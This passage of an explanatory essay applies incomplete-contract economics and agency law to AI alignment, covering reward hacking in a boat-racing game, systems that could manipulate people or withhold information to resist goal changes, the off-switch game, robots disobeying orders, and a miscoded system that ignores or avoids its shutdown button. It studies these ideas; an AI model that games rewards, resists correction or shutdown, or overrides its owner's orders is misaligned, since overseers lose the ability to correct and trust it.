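Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, groups of two buyers and two sellers traded a product, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation. A buyer chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible one with a range of prices up to 140. The sellers then competed in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range.

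Next, a computer randomly set the seller's cost, with an 80 percent chance of 20 and a 20 percent chance of 80. A rigid price was always too low to cover the higher cost, so when the cost was 80 there was no trade and each side got 10 points. Under a flexible contract, the buyer saw the cost and then picked a price from the range. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cut the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller an extra 5, so a seller who cared only about money would not have chosen it.

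| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Low quality when costs were low | 6% | 25% |
| Low quality when costs were high | no trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average earnings | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average earnings | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers punished buyers four times as often under flexible contracts, even though sellers were paid more under those contracts. Ordinary theories of fairness don't explain this well, since they predict that sellers will also strongly resent a rigid price that leaves them with very little. If sellers had cared only about money, buyers would have expected to earn 93 points from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one. Instead, buyers earned 9 points less from flexible contracts than from rigid ones.

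The authors then lowered the top of the price range to 95, which left buyers only one possible price when costs were high, and low quality in those cases fell from 30 to 5 percent. They also replaced the auction with a random draw from the same prices, and low quality under rigid contracts rose from 6 to 16 percent. In an earlier version without an auction, which Fehr, Hart and Zehnder describe in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, low quality under rigid contracts reached 33 percent. Most offices don't auction the manager's duties, so an owner who imposes a rigid rule can't count on the manager to accept it as the sellers accepted the auction price.

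The results also leave some room for doubt. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 27 never chose low quality, which fits plain self-interest just as well, and another 10 clearly contradicted the theory. Flexibility hurt the buyers, but buyers' and sellers' average earnings add up to about 96 points under either contract, because the extra trades made up for the shading. And since normal quality was the cheaper choice, the experiment shows when people will pay to hurt someone who disappoints them, but not that they will keep to the spirit of an agreement when that is expensive, which is the case Levin's condition covers.

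In a follow-up paper, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder report that the central effect survived when people could make informal agreements and renegotiate. Hart helped devise both the theory and these tests, so work by others is especially useful. Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt reported in 2015 that sellers renegotiating a contract asked for smaller markups than sellers bargaining from the same position without one. This supports the idea that an earlier contract shapes what people think they can ask for, though it concerns their demands and not the quality of their work.

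### Writing the spirit down

If people fall out over the spirit of an agreement, perhaps they should put it in writing. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose adding six guiding principles to a formal contract: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. By loyalty they mean treating the other side's interests as comparably important to one's own, and by equity they mean seeking proportionate outcomes. The parties apply these when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. (AI researchers had already asked whether social norms could supply missing terms for AI systems.)

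Their model concerns how big a concession one side should make after a bad surprise. Suppose a colleague leaves just before the servers arrive, and the manager faces months of extra work. Temporary help would cost the owner $4,000 and spare him $8,000 worth of trouble, and she could also pay for only part of it. If each thinks only of themselves, she offers nothing and he feels entitled to the full $4,000 of help. They miss the net gain of $4,000 from hiring help, and with θ at 0.25 he shades by another $2,000.

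With the principles in place, each puts some weight k on what the other gets. In one version of the model, the owner thinks the fair share of help is the one that maximises

(1 − k) × √(what she saves) + k × √(what he is spared)

and the manager uses the same formula with the weights swapped. If k is one third, she thinks she should pay for a third of the help and he thinks she should pay for eight ninths. They still disagree, but their total loss falls from $6,000 to about $3,800. They would agree completely only if each gave the other's interests equal weight, and Frydlinger and Hart don't expect people to go that far. The model also assumes that writing the principles down raises k, which is the very thing a sceptic would question.

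One case involves a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island, whose contract with the local health authority didn't spell out when a heavier workload would bring more funding. Their workload soared around 2009, and the authority didn't provide the extra hours they asked for. Some doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' privileges. In 2018 the two sides signed a new contract with guiding principles. When Covid-19 arrived, the number of patients fell by 60 percent, though those who remained were sicker. The contract said nothing about pandemics, but the doctors agreed to cut their hours, and therefore their pay, in a way that kept everyone employed.

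Accenture, a consulting firm, had a similar problem with ISS, which ran its Dutch offices. Accenture gave ISS poor scores for merely meeting the contract's requirements, and ISS made sure to perform well when Accenture was measuring. People on both sides told the researchers that trust improved after the companies adopted the new approach in 2017.

These cases are encouraging, but they can't show how much the principles contributed. The parties also held long face-to-face discussions, agreed on shared goals and set up regular meetings, any of which might have helped. Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge this and rely on participants who credit the principles. Frydlinger helped develop the method and has advised other firms on using it, although he wasn't involved in these two deals.

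Some of these principles probably narrow an agent's readings of his instructions more than others. "Equity" seems mostly to change what the owner and the manager argue about, from whether the extra work is part of his job to whether a third of the help is a fair share. "Loyalty" adds a lot between a hospital and its doctors, but less between a principal and a legal agent, who already owes it. Honesty is more useful, at least if both sides understand it to include saying how one has read an unclear instruction. A manager who has promised that can't quietly wait two months for prices to fall, however fair he thinks waiting would be. He has to tell the owner, who can then tell him about the insurer's deadline.

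## 2006–2020: Goals without deadlines

The owner never told the manager when to replace the servers, and the manager may have good or bad reasons for waiting. Economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile and how a principal can manage an agent who prefers to wait, or who can't wait long enough. The law has its own defaults for how long the manager is entitled to wait.

### The value of waiting

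Waiting can be valuable when a choice is hard to undo and more information is coming. Suppose the owner is considering a $100,000 backup system. It will be worth $150,000 if the firm wins a big contract next month and $70,000 if it doesn't, with equal odds. (The office figures in this section are invented.) If she buys today, she gains $10,000 on average. If she waits and buys only after a win, she gains $50,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages $25,000. Even if the delay costs her $10,000, waiting still gains her $15,000 on average, more than buying today.

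Economists call the chance to invest later a real option, by analogy with the options that traders buy and sell. Investing today uses the option up, so the investment has to be worth more than its price. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, use the standard formula for how much more. A project costs I and is worth θX, where θ is its quality and X is a market price that drifts up at rate α with volatility σ. The investor should act the first time that

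θX = β/(β − 1) × I

where β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0, and r is the discount rate. They illustrate their model with a discount rate of 15 percent, growth of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent. Those figures make β about 2.09, so the investor should wait until the project is worth roughly 1.92 times what it costs.

If the owner could return the backup system for a full refund, she would have much less reason to wait, since she could buy it today and change her mind next month.

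### Wait, ask or buy

The manager's problem is a little different. He has to replace the servers sooner or later, and he doesn't know everything the owner needs. Suppose that buying now costs 100. In a month the price will be 70 or 100, with equal chance, and waiting costs 10 in repairs to the old machines. With probability q, the owner has a need this month that she hasn't mentioned, such as the insurer's deadline, and missing it costs 60. Asking her takes 2 worth of her time and reveals whether the need exists. On average, the three choices cost

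- buy now: 100
- wait without asking: 10 + ½ × 70 + ½ × 100 + 60q = 95 + 60q
- ask, then buy if she has the need and wait if she doesn't: 2 + 100q + 95(1 − q) = 97 + 5q

Waiting is cheaper than asking when 55q < 2, so he should wait without asking if q is below 2/55, or about 3.6 percent. Asking is cheaper than buying when 5q < 3, so he should ask if q is between 2/55 and 3/5, and buy now if q is above 3/5.

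| Chance of an unstated need | Buy now | Wait | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 96.2 | 97.1 | Wait |
| 20% | 100 | 107 | 98 | Ask |
| 70% | 100 | 137 | 100.5 | Buy |

He should stop asking once the need becomes likely, because by then she would usually tell him to buy, so asking would rarely change what he does.

The exact boundaries depend on the invented numbers, but the rule is the same as for the five-year rental offer, with waiting in place of signing. He should ask over a wide range of q here because the loss from asking is small compared with the loss from a missed need. If the loss from asking were more than about 4.6, he should never ask, and should instead wait if q is below 1/12 and buy otherwise.

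The manager has to guess q, and the owner loses more if the guess is too low than if it is too high. If the manager thinks q is 2 percent when it is really 20 percent, he waits, and the owner loses 9 more on average than if he had asked. If he asks when q is really 2 percent, he wastes only 0.9. An agent who knows little about his principal's other commitments should therefore usually ask.

This assumes he cares about her losses as much as she does. If he counted only a tenth of the 60, he would never ask, and he would wait unless the chance of a hidden need was above 5/6.

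The calculation also covers only one month. If the price doesn't fall and the same gamble comes up again, he has the same reason to wait, and he may have it every month after that. If he keeps waiting until the price drops, there is a one in eight chance that he will still be waiting after three months. The owner answered in March that she didn't need the servers that month, but her answer doesn't cover June, so at some point he has to ask again.

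### Agents who prefer to act late or early

Timing gets harder when the agent is biased towards acting late or early. Grenadier and his co-authors give the examples of a plant manager who wants to delay closing a plant because he would have to move house, and a product manager who wants an early launch to build up his own department. They found that the direction of the bias matters a great deal for timing, though it doesn't in the static delegation model, because a principal can still wait if she learns it is too early but can't go back if she learns it is too late.

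In their simplest example, rescaled to weeks, the best time to buy is somewhere between week 8 and week 16, with every moment equally likely, and only the manager knows when it is. The owner's loss is the square of the number of weeks she misses it by.

First suppose the manager always prefers to buy a week late. The owner keeps the decision and lets him advise her as the weeks pass. If the best time is week 10, he keeps quiet until week 11 and then recommends buying. She realises the best time was a week ago, but waiting longer would make things worse, so she buys at once. He knows she will, so he has no reason to distort his advice. If he still hasn't spoken by week 15, the best time must be between weeks 14 and 16, and she does best to buy without waiting for him.

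Now suppose he prefers to buy a week early. If the best time is week 10, he would like to recommend week 9. But she would infer that the best time was still a week away, and wait. This is the cheap-talk problem again, and the most he can credibly tell her is roughly whether the best time falls before or after week 10.

| What the owner does | Loss if he prefers a week late | Loss if he prefers a week early |
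|---|---|---|
| Fixes week 12 in advance | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Asks him once, at the start | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Lets him decide | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the decision and listens as the weeks pass | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Lets him decide only until week 15, or only from week 9 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The 2.33 in the fourth row relies on a result from their fuller model, in which repeated conversations with an early-biased agent are no more useful than a single one.

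The owner therefore gains nothing by delegating to an agent who likes to delay, since she does at least as well by keeping the decision and following his advice up to a point. If the agent likes to act early and his bias is small, she does better by handing over the decision than by keeping it and listening to his advice. She does better still by refusing to buy before week 9 and then leaving the timing to him.

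In an extension by Grenadier and colleagues, the principal sometimes discovers the facts for herself. A late-biased agent then speaks up sooner, because he gains less by holding back when she may find out anyway.

For the office, this suggests that a manager's tendency to delay is easier to tolerate than a tendency to rush. But the owner in the model knows the purchase is pending and can go ahead without him at any time. If the office's owner thinks he ordered the servers weeks ago, she won't know to step in, and his delay may last until something breaks.

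### Deadlines in place of trust

The manager may also be slow because he isn't working on the task. Suppose the owner pays him to get an old accounting program running on the new machines, and she can see whether it runs but not what he does. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project like this. It costs c a week to fund. If the agent works, success arrives at an average rate of λ a week and is worth Π to the principal. If he diverts the funds to something he enjoys more, he gains φ a week and the project can't succeed.

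Suppose a working manager succeeds after ten weeks on average (so λ is 0.1), success is worth $60,000, and the project costs $1,000 a week. However long he has been at it, another ten weeks on average will finish the job, so carrying on is always worth $60,000 − $10,000 = $50,000. An owner who did the work herself would never give up. But when she relies on an agent who might divert the funds, her best contract has a deadline of

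T = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − c)/φ]

A longer deadline makes success more likely, but it also makes the manager more expensive to motivate. If he finishes early, he gives up what he could have gained by diverting funds until the deadline, so she has to compensate him for that. With a 23-week deadline and a possible gain of $500 a week from diversion, his reward falls from about $16,500 for immediate success to $5,000 for success at the last moment.

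The formula also gives the chance that the deadline will kill a project that would have succeeded, which is φ/(λΠ − c).

| His weekly gain from diverting funds | Best deadline | Chance of abandoning the project |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 46 weeks | 1% |
| $500 | 23 weeks | 10% |
| $1,000 | 16 weeks | 20% |

As φ approaches zero, the deadline becomes infinitely long. So in this model the deadline is only a substitute for trust, and using it means the owner sometimes abandons a project that is still worth $50,000 to finish.

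In *Deadlines in Product Development*, Zhang (2015) explains why a principal might also stop early when nobody knows whether the project can succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old program can run on the new machines. If it can, each month of work has a 50% chance of getting it running. The manager values the effort of a month's work at $1,000, and the owner values success at $8,000.

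If the first month fails, the chance that the job is possible drops to one third, so a second month has only one chance in six of succeeding. The owner would have to offer $6,000 for success to make the second month worthwhile for him. But then he could loaf through the first month and try in the second. Knowing that he hadn't tried yet, he would put his chance of earning the $6,000 at one in four and expect to come out $500 ahead. To stop this, she has to offer $6,000 in the first month too.

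If she commits to ending the project after one month, $4,000 is enough. Her average profit is then $1,000, compared with $750 if she pays for work in both months. So she gains by committing to stop, even though a second month would still be worth $333 more than it costs.

Zhang finds that hard deadlines suit projects that are less promising, are less valuable or take more effort. Surprisingly, they may also be more useful with a more productive agent. A capable agent's failure is stronger evidence that the job can't be done, so the reward for trying again has to be larger.

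Zhang also surveyed 105 people who had worked in product development. They tended to agree that some products were still worth continuing when the deadline arrived, with an average answer of 3.8 on a five-point scale. This fits the theory, but it would also fit equally well if managers had set their deadlines too early.

These deadlines work only if the principal keeps to them, but when the date comes she will want to extend it. Zhang gives the example of the LEGO Group, which publishes the dates of its development reviews in company guidelines that are laborious to revise. An owner who sees her manager every day has no such obstacle to extending a deadline. In *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, Honryo (2026) studies a different setting, where a decision maker judges someone as evidence arrives over time, and finds that a deadline she can't commit to leaves her worse off than no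 deadline.

### Procrastination

Everyone in these models delays for a reason that makes sense to them, but people also put things off against their own interests. According to Zhang's summary, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 1999 that people procrastinate because they overvalue how they feel now. Suppose moving the old files would be a burden of 10 to the manager whenever he does it, and each week of delay adds 1. He gives anything after today only 80 percent of its proper weight. Moving the files today feels like a burden of 10, and moving them next week feels like 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so he puts it off. Next week he makes the same comparison. If he believes each time that he will do it the following week, he may never do it.

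A deadline can help this manager as well as the owner, and he might ask for one. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found in 2002 that people who know they have this problem will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. Sharing the task may make the delay worse. Alessandro Bonatti and Johannes Hörner showed in 2011 that members of a team put off effort in the hope that someone else's will be enough, and that a deadline speeds up the whole team.

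If the manager says he is "watching the market", the owner can ask what price would make him buy and when he expects to know. A manager who is waiting for information should be able to answer. One who is procrastinating can invent an answer, but the owner then has a date on which to check.

### Asking for a progress report

A single deadline works less well when the job has a stage that the principal can't observe. Suppose the manager has to find a way to convert the old files before he can move them. If he still has no method a few days before the deadline, he has almost no chance of finishing both stages, so he stops trying. The owner would like to end the project at that point, but if she dismisses managers who report no progress, they will all report progress. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had come across false reports.

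They nevertheless show that the principal should ask the agent about his progress, provided she is careful about how she responds to the answer. Their best contract begins with a soft deadline, before which the agent doesn't have to report anything. If the project isn't finished by then, she asks him whether he has completed the first stage. If he has, she gives him a short, hard deadline for the second. If he hasn't, he goes on probation, during which she may end the project at random. Once he reports progress, he gets the same short deadline.

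Suppose the short deadline is six weeks. A manager with no progress could falsely claim to have finished the first stage and divert the funds for six weeks. Under the contract, probation also lasts six weeks on average if he makes no progress, so he gains nothing by lying. A manager who has finished the first stage prefers a guaranteed six weeks to the risk that the project ends tomorrow. Both therefore tell the truth, and the one without progress keeps working because he might still succeed.

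Few owners would decide by lottery whether to end a project, but Green and Taylor see a rough equivalent in research funding, where funders are often vague about what will happen if a progress report is late.

They also find that the principal gains by making progress reports slightly troublesome, for instance by requiring paperwork. This makes a false claim less attractive, and an agent who finishes before the soft deadline never has to fill in the form. The manager's question about the owner's needs should not be made troublesome in this way, because he asks it to learn something from her, and paperwork would make him more likely to guess.

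### A deadline that moves

Some deadlines are easier to keep. In *Dynamic delegation of experimentation*, Guo (2016) studies an agent who tests a new idea on a principal's behalf. The agent values success more than the principal does, so he wants to keep testing for longer. He also knows more than she does about how promising the idea was at the start.

If a product is good, successes arrive at an average rate of λ, and if it is bad they never arrive. Every month without a success makes both sides more pessimistic. Guo's slides for the paper give the point at which each would give up, as a probability that the product is good:

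p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η)

Here r is the discount rate, and η is how much more a good product would earn than the same resources would earn elsewhere, divided by what they would earn elsewhere. Suppose r is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.4 a year, and η is 1 for the firm but 3 for its product manager, who hopes for a promotion. The firm would stop when the probability fell to 1/6, and the manager would stop at 1/16. Starting from even odds, the firm would give up after about four years and the manager after nearly seven.

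If the firm asked the manager how promising the product was, he would exaggerate to get more time. The best contract in Guo's model gives him a deadline and complete freedom until then. Encouraging results extend the deadline, and he has to stop if the deadline passes without them. A manager with a poor product gives up voluntarily, but later than the firm would like. A manager with an excellent product may run out of time even though the firm would let him continue if it knew what he knows.

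Unlike the deadlines in the models of Zhang and of Green and Taylor, this is one the firm doesn't regret when it arrives. The firm still can't tell an excellent product from a fairly good one, and the average product that has reached the deadline without a success is presumably no longer worth the money. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko point out that this would change if the agent wanted to experiment less than the principal, who would then be tempted to break her own rules, much as she is tempted to delay when an agent wants to buy too early.

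### Reasonable time and lapsed authority

The owner in our example has set no deadline. Under the usual default in contract law, someone who agrees to do something without naming a date must do it within a reasonable time. In the United States, § 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies this rule to sales of goods. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A month of comparing server prices is probably reasonable, but six months probably isn't if the old machines keep failing.

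The manager's authority to buy can also end. Under § 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer agree to his acting for her. Suppose that five months after giving the instruction, the owner announces that the firm will move all its files to a rented service, but forgets to cancel the servers. If the manager then orders them, he almost certainly acts without authority, even if he failed to make the connection, because he should have realised that she no longer wanted them.

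On DeMott's account of the agent's role, the manager also can't rely on what the owner wanted five months ago. But a supplier who reasonably believes that the manager still buys for the firm may be able to hold the owner to the order, because under § 3.11 the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority.

An agent who waits long enough may therefore be both late in doing the job and no longer entitled to do it, which leaves him little choice but to ask the owner. He could avoid most of this by telling her at the start that he plans to wait for a lower price until the end of next month and then buy at whatever the price is. If she reads that and doesn't object, he has much better reason to believe she is content to wait, and she knows when to expect the servers.

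## 2016–2020: AI systems as agents with incomplete goals

Suppose the owner gives the server job to an AI system instead of a manager. The system draws no wage, has no career to protect and can't be sued. In many AI systems, the nearest thing to a contract is a reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. Designers train the system by letting it try actions and adjusting it towards those that score well. A complete reward function would score each action exactly as the people concerned would value it, much as a complete contract would provide for every event.

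Real reward functions fall short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling a few targets instead of finishing the race. They argue that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, because designers leave things out for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts.

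| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | Design and engineering take effort |
| Nobody can describe the term or prove a breach | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| A court will fill the gap if there is a dispute | Some third party will fill the gap |
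| One side gains from silence | Designers hide information on purpose, or a system protects its current reward |

Of these pairs, planned revision is a close match. Like an investor who can wait, designers can release a system now or hold it back until they know more about what to reward. The last pair is looser because designers don't bargain with their systems, though they do sometimes hide data from a system so that it learns something more general. A more advanced system that expected designers to rewrite its reward might also withhold information from them to prevent the change.

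Another difference is that the seller in Shavell's example knows when he has reached a gap, because he has no instruction. A reward function always returns a score. Breaking a vase scores zero whether the designers never thought about vases or thought about them and didn't care, so nothing prompts the system to stop and ask.

### The box-carrier and the vase

In one example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path, and the robot knocks it over. The vase comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others.

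Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what would happen if the owner hired a person on the same terms, with pay for each box and no mention of vases. The person would walk around the vase. She knows the owner might charge her for breaking it or not hire her again, and she would probably feel ashamed. In effect, her contract has an implied term about vases, which she can work out from the law and customs around her. Implied terms also protect her, since she can assume she needn't finish the job if the owner locks her out.

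A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need norms from outside the reward function. They think programming in one community's values is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and count the predicted condemnation as a loss, as people do when they feel guilty.

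They propose this as a research programme and do not present a working system. The prediction part looks easier now than it did in 2018, since a chatbot can give a sensible answer about the vase. The harder part is making sure that a system acts on that answer when it is rewarded only for moving boxes.

Outside norms also fill only some gaps. A mover can infer from them that people generally want their vases whole, but an AI system can't use them to work out that the owner's insurer has set a deadline. And they shouldn't override what the principal is known to want. If she has told the mover that she hates the vase and would be glad to see it broken, the community's view of vases matters much less.

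### Weakly and strongly strategic systems

An AI system and its designer in principle share a goal, because the designer chose it. But they can come into conflict once training begins with a reward that differs from what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic". The boat-racing system is an example, and it did not need a plan to deceive anyone. A "strongly strategic" system could rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people to avoid having its goal changed.

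"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" draws two lessons from economics for weakly strategic systems. The first is to do the equivalent of selling the firm to the agent. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the network's overall success, including its revenue and reputation, as well as for accurate tags. A grossly offensive tag would then count for far more than an ordinary mistake. The second lesson comes from Holmström and Milgrom's work on jobs with several parts. Designers can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed but only unreliably for making room for other drivers, so they may do better to keep the reward for speed weak.

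Their suggestions about strongly strategic systems are more speculative. When people renegotiate a contract, the old terms affect what each side will accept, and a system's existing reward could have the same effect. Suppose a system expects 50 points from its present goal. If a new goal offers only 30, the system has a reason to resist the change, so the designers might have to "buy it out" with at least 50. The system would also have a reason to raise its expected reward before the goal is renegotiated.

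They also ask whether a system's willingness to seek human input could show how well its goals match its owner's. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on education. If studying is much harder for less able people, employers can learn something about a graduate's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. Similarly, a system whose goals are far from its owner's loses more when she replaces its choice with hers, so it should be less willing to ask for her input.

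Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that counting a system's questions won't reveal whether it is well aligned. A badly aligned system could ask the owner about cable colours all day and sign a five-year rental without asking her. They suggest looking at the substance of the questions. Even then, a system that rarely asks might be hiding something, or it might already know what she wants.

### The off-switch game

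The buy-out problem would disappear if an agent wanted people to correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled an agent that does. A robot, their word for any AI system, is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants whatever is best for her, and it has three options:

- act without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth E[U] on average
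- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

If she judges correctly, she allows the action only when U is above zero. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the best the robot can do is to act if the average is positive and switch itself off if it isn't, which is worth max(E[U], 0). So the gain from deferring to her is

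E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because she picks the better option in each case, while the robot has to pick one option for all of them. It is above zero whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

Suppose the AI system that is replacing the servers wants to wipe the old machines tonight. There is a 0.7 chance that the owner has already copied everything she needs, in which case wiping them is worth +10. Otherwise it is worth −20. (The office figures in this section are invented.)

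- Acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Deferring yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The gain is 6, the average harm she prevents by saying no. A system that compared only acting with doing nothing would have wiped the machines, since 1 is more than 0.

This is the calculation for the five-year rental offer without the charge for the owner's time. If asking her would take more than 6 worth of her time, the system should go ahead without asking.

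Deferring benefits the robot because her answer depends on U. If a coin flip decided whether to switch the robot off, deferring would yield an expected 0.5, which is less than the 1 expected from acting. So the robot has a reason to keep the off switch if a sensible person controls it, but not if shutdowns are random.

### A principal who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring yields

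0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring is better than acting when 7 − 13e > 1, which means e must be below 6/13, or about 46 percent. A system this unsure should defer even to an owner who is right only slightly more often than a coin flip. But the limit on e falls quickly as the system becomes more confident.

| Chance that wiping is good | Acting | Deferring to an owner who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring still wins |
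|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and let the human allow the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the owner would wrongly stop a good wipe 27 percent of the time but allow a harmful one only 12 percent of the time. Deferring would then yield about 4.4, still well above 1.

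"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot is sometimes right to ignore a human, and gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain how much the human values its action defers only if the human never errs.

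Designers could make every system very unsure of itself, but a system with too little confidence isn't much use. In the paper's simulations, the loss from adding doubt was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also notes that in its model the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The system in the office might, for example, search the owner's files for copies instead of asking her.

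The model shows when deferring benefits the principal, but it doesn't show when the agent is entitled to act without asking. If a system is 99 percent sure and its owner errs 5 percent of the time, it does better on average by wiping the machines without asking. It still wouldn't be entitled to do so if she had told it not to touch them.

### When disobedience helps

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human reacts. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human instead gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know the human's preferences at first but learns about them from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. Estimating someone's goals from their behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning.

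They measure the benefit of letting the robot decide as

Δ = E[value of the robot's choice − value of the order]

If the robot's model of the human is correct and the robot makes the best use of what it has learned, Δ is never negative, because the robot can always choose to obey. It obeys every order only if the human never errs. Suppose the owner has picked the quieter of two similar machines nine times out of ten, and then orders the louder one at the same price. The most likely explanation may be that she made a mistake, and an agent that sends the quieter one will probably please her.

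The more erratic the human is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants. In the long run, the robot follows only the orders that match what she wants.

All this depends on the system's list of things the human might care about. Suppose the system thinks its owner cares only about price and speed, but she also cares about noise because the servers will stand next to her desk. She tells the system to buy servers that are quiet, slow and expensive. No weighting of price and speed could make that the best choice, so the system, which doesn't know that she cares about noise, concludes that she has made a mistake and buys something else.

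Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with randomly generated preferences. Robots whose models left out features the human cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had followed every order. So it is safer to give a system too many possible concerns than too few.

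They also propose a test for whether the robot's list of features is complete. The robot obeys the first ten orders, even those it would not have chosen to follow, and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would have led it to follow that order. If the list is complete, they nearly always should. If they often don't, something is probably missing, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

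They conclude that designers should eventually let robots decide when to obey, but that robots should err on the side of obedience until the models are better. That seems sensible, though the comparison leaves out that a good manager would call the owner and ask whether she really meant the slow, expensive one. The robot in the model can only obey or disobey.

Asking an owner what she wants can also reveal things that even perfect inference from her actions would not. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the difficulty arises when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose the owner is either loyal to her usual supplier and always buys from it, or cares only about price and picks at random between it and a rival that charges the same. If the two are equally likely at first, then after one order from the usual supplier there is a two-thirds chance that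 she is loyal. The system can't learn more than that from the order, even if she made no mistake in placing it.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the incentive to defer can vanish when it is most needed. In his example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the human knows which case applies. The designers have written the scoring correctly in 90 percent of systems, but in the other 10 percent a sign error makes the system score the −50 as +54.

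A faulty system takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it expects either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In 5 percent of all cases this leads to the loss of 50, an average loss of 2.5 for the human. The remaining cases add at most 1.45 on average, so she would be better off not using the system.

An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to respond to it. The system treats her command as evidence about which of the two cases it is in, but it scores carrying on higher in both, so it carries on. It gives no weight to the possibility that its designers made a sign error, so it can't treat her command as evidence of one.

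If the designers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and press the button if the system takes the risky one. She then earns 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty system has a reason to avoid situations in which the button works, if it can. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares such a system to a crafty employee who uses legal technicalities to avoid dismissal.

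Carey also tries rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly, which makes it useless. If the reward only offsets what the system would lose by shutting down, trivial details can decide the result. The system leaves the button alone if interfering with it has a slight disadvantage, but interferes if doing so brings a small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

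The test that Milli and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. If a system can't distinguish two of the human's actions, one good and one bad, it will predict her behaviour perfectly during the trial period, pass the test, and then do the bad one.

Carey invented the 10 percent chance of a sign error, and his examples can't show how often designers make such mistakes. But people want an off switch mainly for when the design is wrong, so a guarantee that assumes a correct design doesn't hold when they need it. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system fails.

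These systems have no equivalent of the law's requirement that an agent's belief be reasonable. Under that requirement, a manager who believes that "stop" means "carry on" gains no authority from that belief. The robot, however, defers only as far as its own beliefs favor deferring, even if those beliefs are unreasonable.

### Goals that leave something out

Carey's system has a mistake in its goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines goals that are correct but incomplete.

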